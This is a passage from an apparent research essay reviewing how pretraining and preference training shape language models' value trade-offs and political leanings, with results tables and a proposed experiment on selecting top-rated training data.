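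Pretraining also affects how a model trades off values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a test from psychology in which someone has to comment on, say, a friend's bad cake. They used a model's choice between phrases such as "not amazing" and blunter ones to estimate how much weight it gives to honesty, to kindness and to how it comes across. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of ratings or method. They had first fine-tuned every model on the preferred answers alone, a form of top-rated selection, but they didn't measure the effect of that step.

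Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) audited the training data of several open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Olmo 3's broad web mix had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the more heavily filtered mix used late in pretraining had 1.66. This is some evidence against the idea that quality filtering pushes a corpus to the left, although the two mixes also differ in their sources. The ratio in the fine-tuning data was 6.28, though under 3% of those examples leaned either way. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. With only eight issues and no retraining, this correlation can't establish that the data caused the models' stances.

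### How a majority view grows in training

To test for cause, researchers have to set the mix of opinions themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this with questions from American opinion surveys. They compared two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers were opposed. They then built eleven training sets, with one group's answer making up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of ten points. Half of the questions appeared in training, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half were used only for testing.

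They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, reinforcement learning or both. If 70% of the examples have the Democratic answer and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table averages the results over models and over comparisons by party, education and religion. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 25.

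| Training | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 |
| Then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Then reinforcement learning | +9 | −8 |
| Then DPO, then reinforcement learning | +4 | −10 |
| Then reinforcement learning, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On covered questions, the models exaggerated the majority view, probably in part because the test records only a model's most likely answer. A model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly would therefore give the majority answer every time. If it sampled its answers, as chatbots usually do, it would give the minority answer 30% of the time.

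Liu and colleagues checked for this by using each model's full spread of probabilities. Amplification shrank but remained, and it shrank most for models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The check doesn't quite remove the problem, because the two groups often have similar views. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option. A model that chooses it 70% of the time exceeds the Democrats' rate and is scored as completely Democratic. So the experiment clearly shows that a model's first choice exaggerates the majority, but it's less clear how much the model's underlying probabilities do.

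When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data, but the models still leaned toward whichever group the data favored.

The results on the other questions are better evidence about values. Negative amplification means only that the models leaned less than their training data did. On party questions that training never covered, they were still on average 19 to 26 points away from an even split, compared with 27 for the training sets. On education, they were only 9 to 14 points away. So the models had learned more than a list of answers, but their lean was weaker on questions they hadn't been trained on. These questions also had the same survey format as the training questions, so a model that sides with Democrats here might behave no differently when it gives advice. On three tests of social bias, the models' scores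 didn't consistently follow their political lean.

### Undoing a lean, and passing it on

Liu and colleagues next tried to remove political lean from models. They started with eleven versions of Llama, whose answers to the covered questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring every version to an even split, using training data that was 40% to 60% Democratic. With DPO, balanced data changed the models' lean little, and a model with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach an even split.

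Combining the methods made existing bias harder to remove. When DPO and then reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, four of the eleven Llama versions never reached an even split, whatever mix the final stage used. Neither did five Qwen versions and eight OLMo versions. This sequence had amplified bias the least, so a training sequence that adds little bias may still be poor at removing existing bias.

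The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues set it 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO or reinforcement learning, so each step could change the model more. Because their experiment compares whole training recipes, it doesn't show that DPO is inherently worse at changing a stance.

The best evidence here that an early lean can persist without showing in a model's current answers comes from Llama models trained in three stages. Those that leaned Democratic in both the first and last stages switched 28% of their Democratic answers after further fine-tuning on Republican ones, while those that leaned Democratic in the last stage but had begun as Republican switched 83%. When Republican-leaning models were fine-tuned on Democratic answers, the figures were 25% and 62%. With two stages, the differences were smaller, at 26% against 37% for Democratic-leaning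 models and 20% against 35% for Republican-leaning ones. Two models with the same score can therefore respond very differently to further training.

A lean can also pass to other models through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leans and had each model answer 15,000 ordinary questions, split evenly among sentence puzzles, general knowledge and school math. They then fine-tuned smaller models from three families on the answers. The smaller models differed in the same direction as the models whose answers they were trained on, whether the results were grouped by task, training path or smaller-model family.

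The math result is the most convincing because the answers were written solutions with no options. In the other two tasks, the answers were option labels, so a student might have copied a teacher's tendency to pick certain positions in a list. Blank and colleagues also transferred sycophancy through neutral comparisons. Given both results, it is risky to assume that a model's answers to neutral questions are neutral training data.

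### What follows for a top-rated slice

These results suggest how a slight preference among raters could become a noticeable stance in the model. Suppose a pool is evenly split on some question, and the side an answer takes has a correlation of 0.1 with its score, which accounts for 1% of the variation in scores. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a top-10% cut turns the even split into roughly 57/43. If fine-tuning then adds the average 15 points that Liu and colleagues measured, the model's first choice favors the majority side by about 72 to 28 on questions the data cover. The lean should be smaller on other questions. Later training on comparisons might not remove it, because the two answers in a standard comparison usually take similar stances.

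Each step in this argument rests on a different experiment, so the steps may not combine. Zeng and colleagues used automated scores to select from a pool written largely by models, and they didn't test stances or attitudes to risk. Bhatia and colleagues tested stances but didn't select data by score. Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions directly, without ratings, and trained on little except opinion questions in their main runs. The amplification persisted when they mixed in general task data, which supports the argument. But nobody has trained a model on only the human behavior that people rated highest and tested whether it holds different values that last.

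Almost any fine-tuning can also disturb a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one fine-tuned to like teams from the American South and the other to like teams from the coasts. Their answers to many political questions changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction, and both models became somewhat less coherent. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarization also changed scores on political tests. Prompt wording changed the scores too, and the effect of each depended on the other.

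Comparing a model before and after training on top-rated examples therefore proves very little. The proper comparison is with a model trained on a random sample from the same pool, with each question asked in many different wordings.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could start by collecting 20 human answers to each of 10,000 questions, including requests for advice where sensible people disagree. Three people would rate each answer, for a total of 600,000 ratings. For each question, the researchers would pick the two highest-rated answers and, separately, two at random. Both sets would cover the same questions, so a difference in values between them couldn't come from a difference in topics.

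To separate values from manner, they would then have one model rewrite both sets in two ways, without changing the advice or the reasons for it. One version would match typical answers in the pool in length, tone and layout, and the other would match top-rated answers. The same model would do all the rewriting so that any traits it adds affect all four sets equally.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for tests that record only a model's choices.

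| Training set | Selection teaches only manner | Selection teaches values through content | Manner brings values with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, typical manner | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Random answers, top-rated manner | No change | No change | Shift |
| Top-rated answers, typical manner | No change | Shift | No change |
| Top-rated answers, top-rated manner | No change | Shift | Shift |

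The last column covers the case where a model infers a character from how its examples are written. A model trained on tidy, cautious-sounding prose might start to make cautious choices, even if the advice in it was no more cautious than average. Google DeepMind's filtering results make this worth testing.

The researchers should use at least two model families and start from pretrained models with no instruction tuning, since earlier fine-tuning would already have set many of their stances. Three training runs per set would be too few. If the share of supportive answers varies by 2 points from seed to seed, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five would take seven or eight runs per set.

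The tests should include contested questions, choices between investments, comments on a friend's cake, and both harmful and harmless requests. Some test topics should be absent from the training data, because a shift on those topics is harder to attribute to copying. Researchers should sample many answers from each model to avoid mistaking a slight preference for a firm one.

To find out whether any shift lasts, researchers could give every model the same further training, first on math and then on a balanced set of opinions, and repeat the tests after each step. They could also fine-tune the models toward the opposite view and see which switch fastest, a test that revealed a hidden lean in experiments by Liu and colleagues. Internal measurements might also help. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that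 simple tools can reveal what a model's narrow fine-tuning was about from changes in its internal activity. Top-rated data covers many subjects, so its traces may be much fainter.

In another version, a second panel with a different background would rate the same answers. If models trained on the two panels' favorites end up with different values, the difference comes from the raters. If both models shift in the same way from the one trained on the random slice, the shift more likely comes from something well-rated answers share, whoever rates them.
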